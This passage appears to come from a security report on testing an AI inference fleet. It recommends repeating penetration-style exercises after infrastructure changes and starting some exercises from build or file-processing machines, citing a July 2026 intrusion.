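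Changes to the fleet can also make old test results unreliable. OpenAI observes that gaps often appear through human error or several unrelated changes made days apart. The operator should repeat the relevant part of the test after upgrading an add-on, adding a group of nodes, changing a network template or connecting a new shared service. A full exercise every six months, each starting from a different kind of server, would be a reasonable minimum for a fleet of this size. One exercise should start from a build machine or file-processing worker, since the July 2026 intrusion didn't begin on an inference server.
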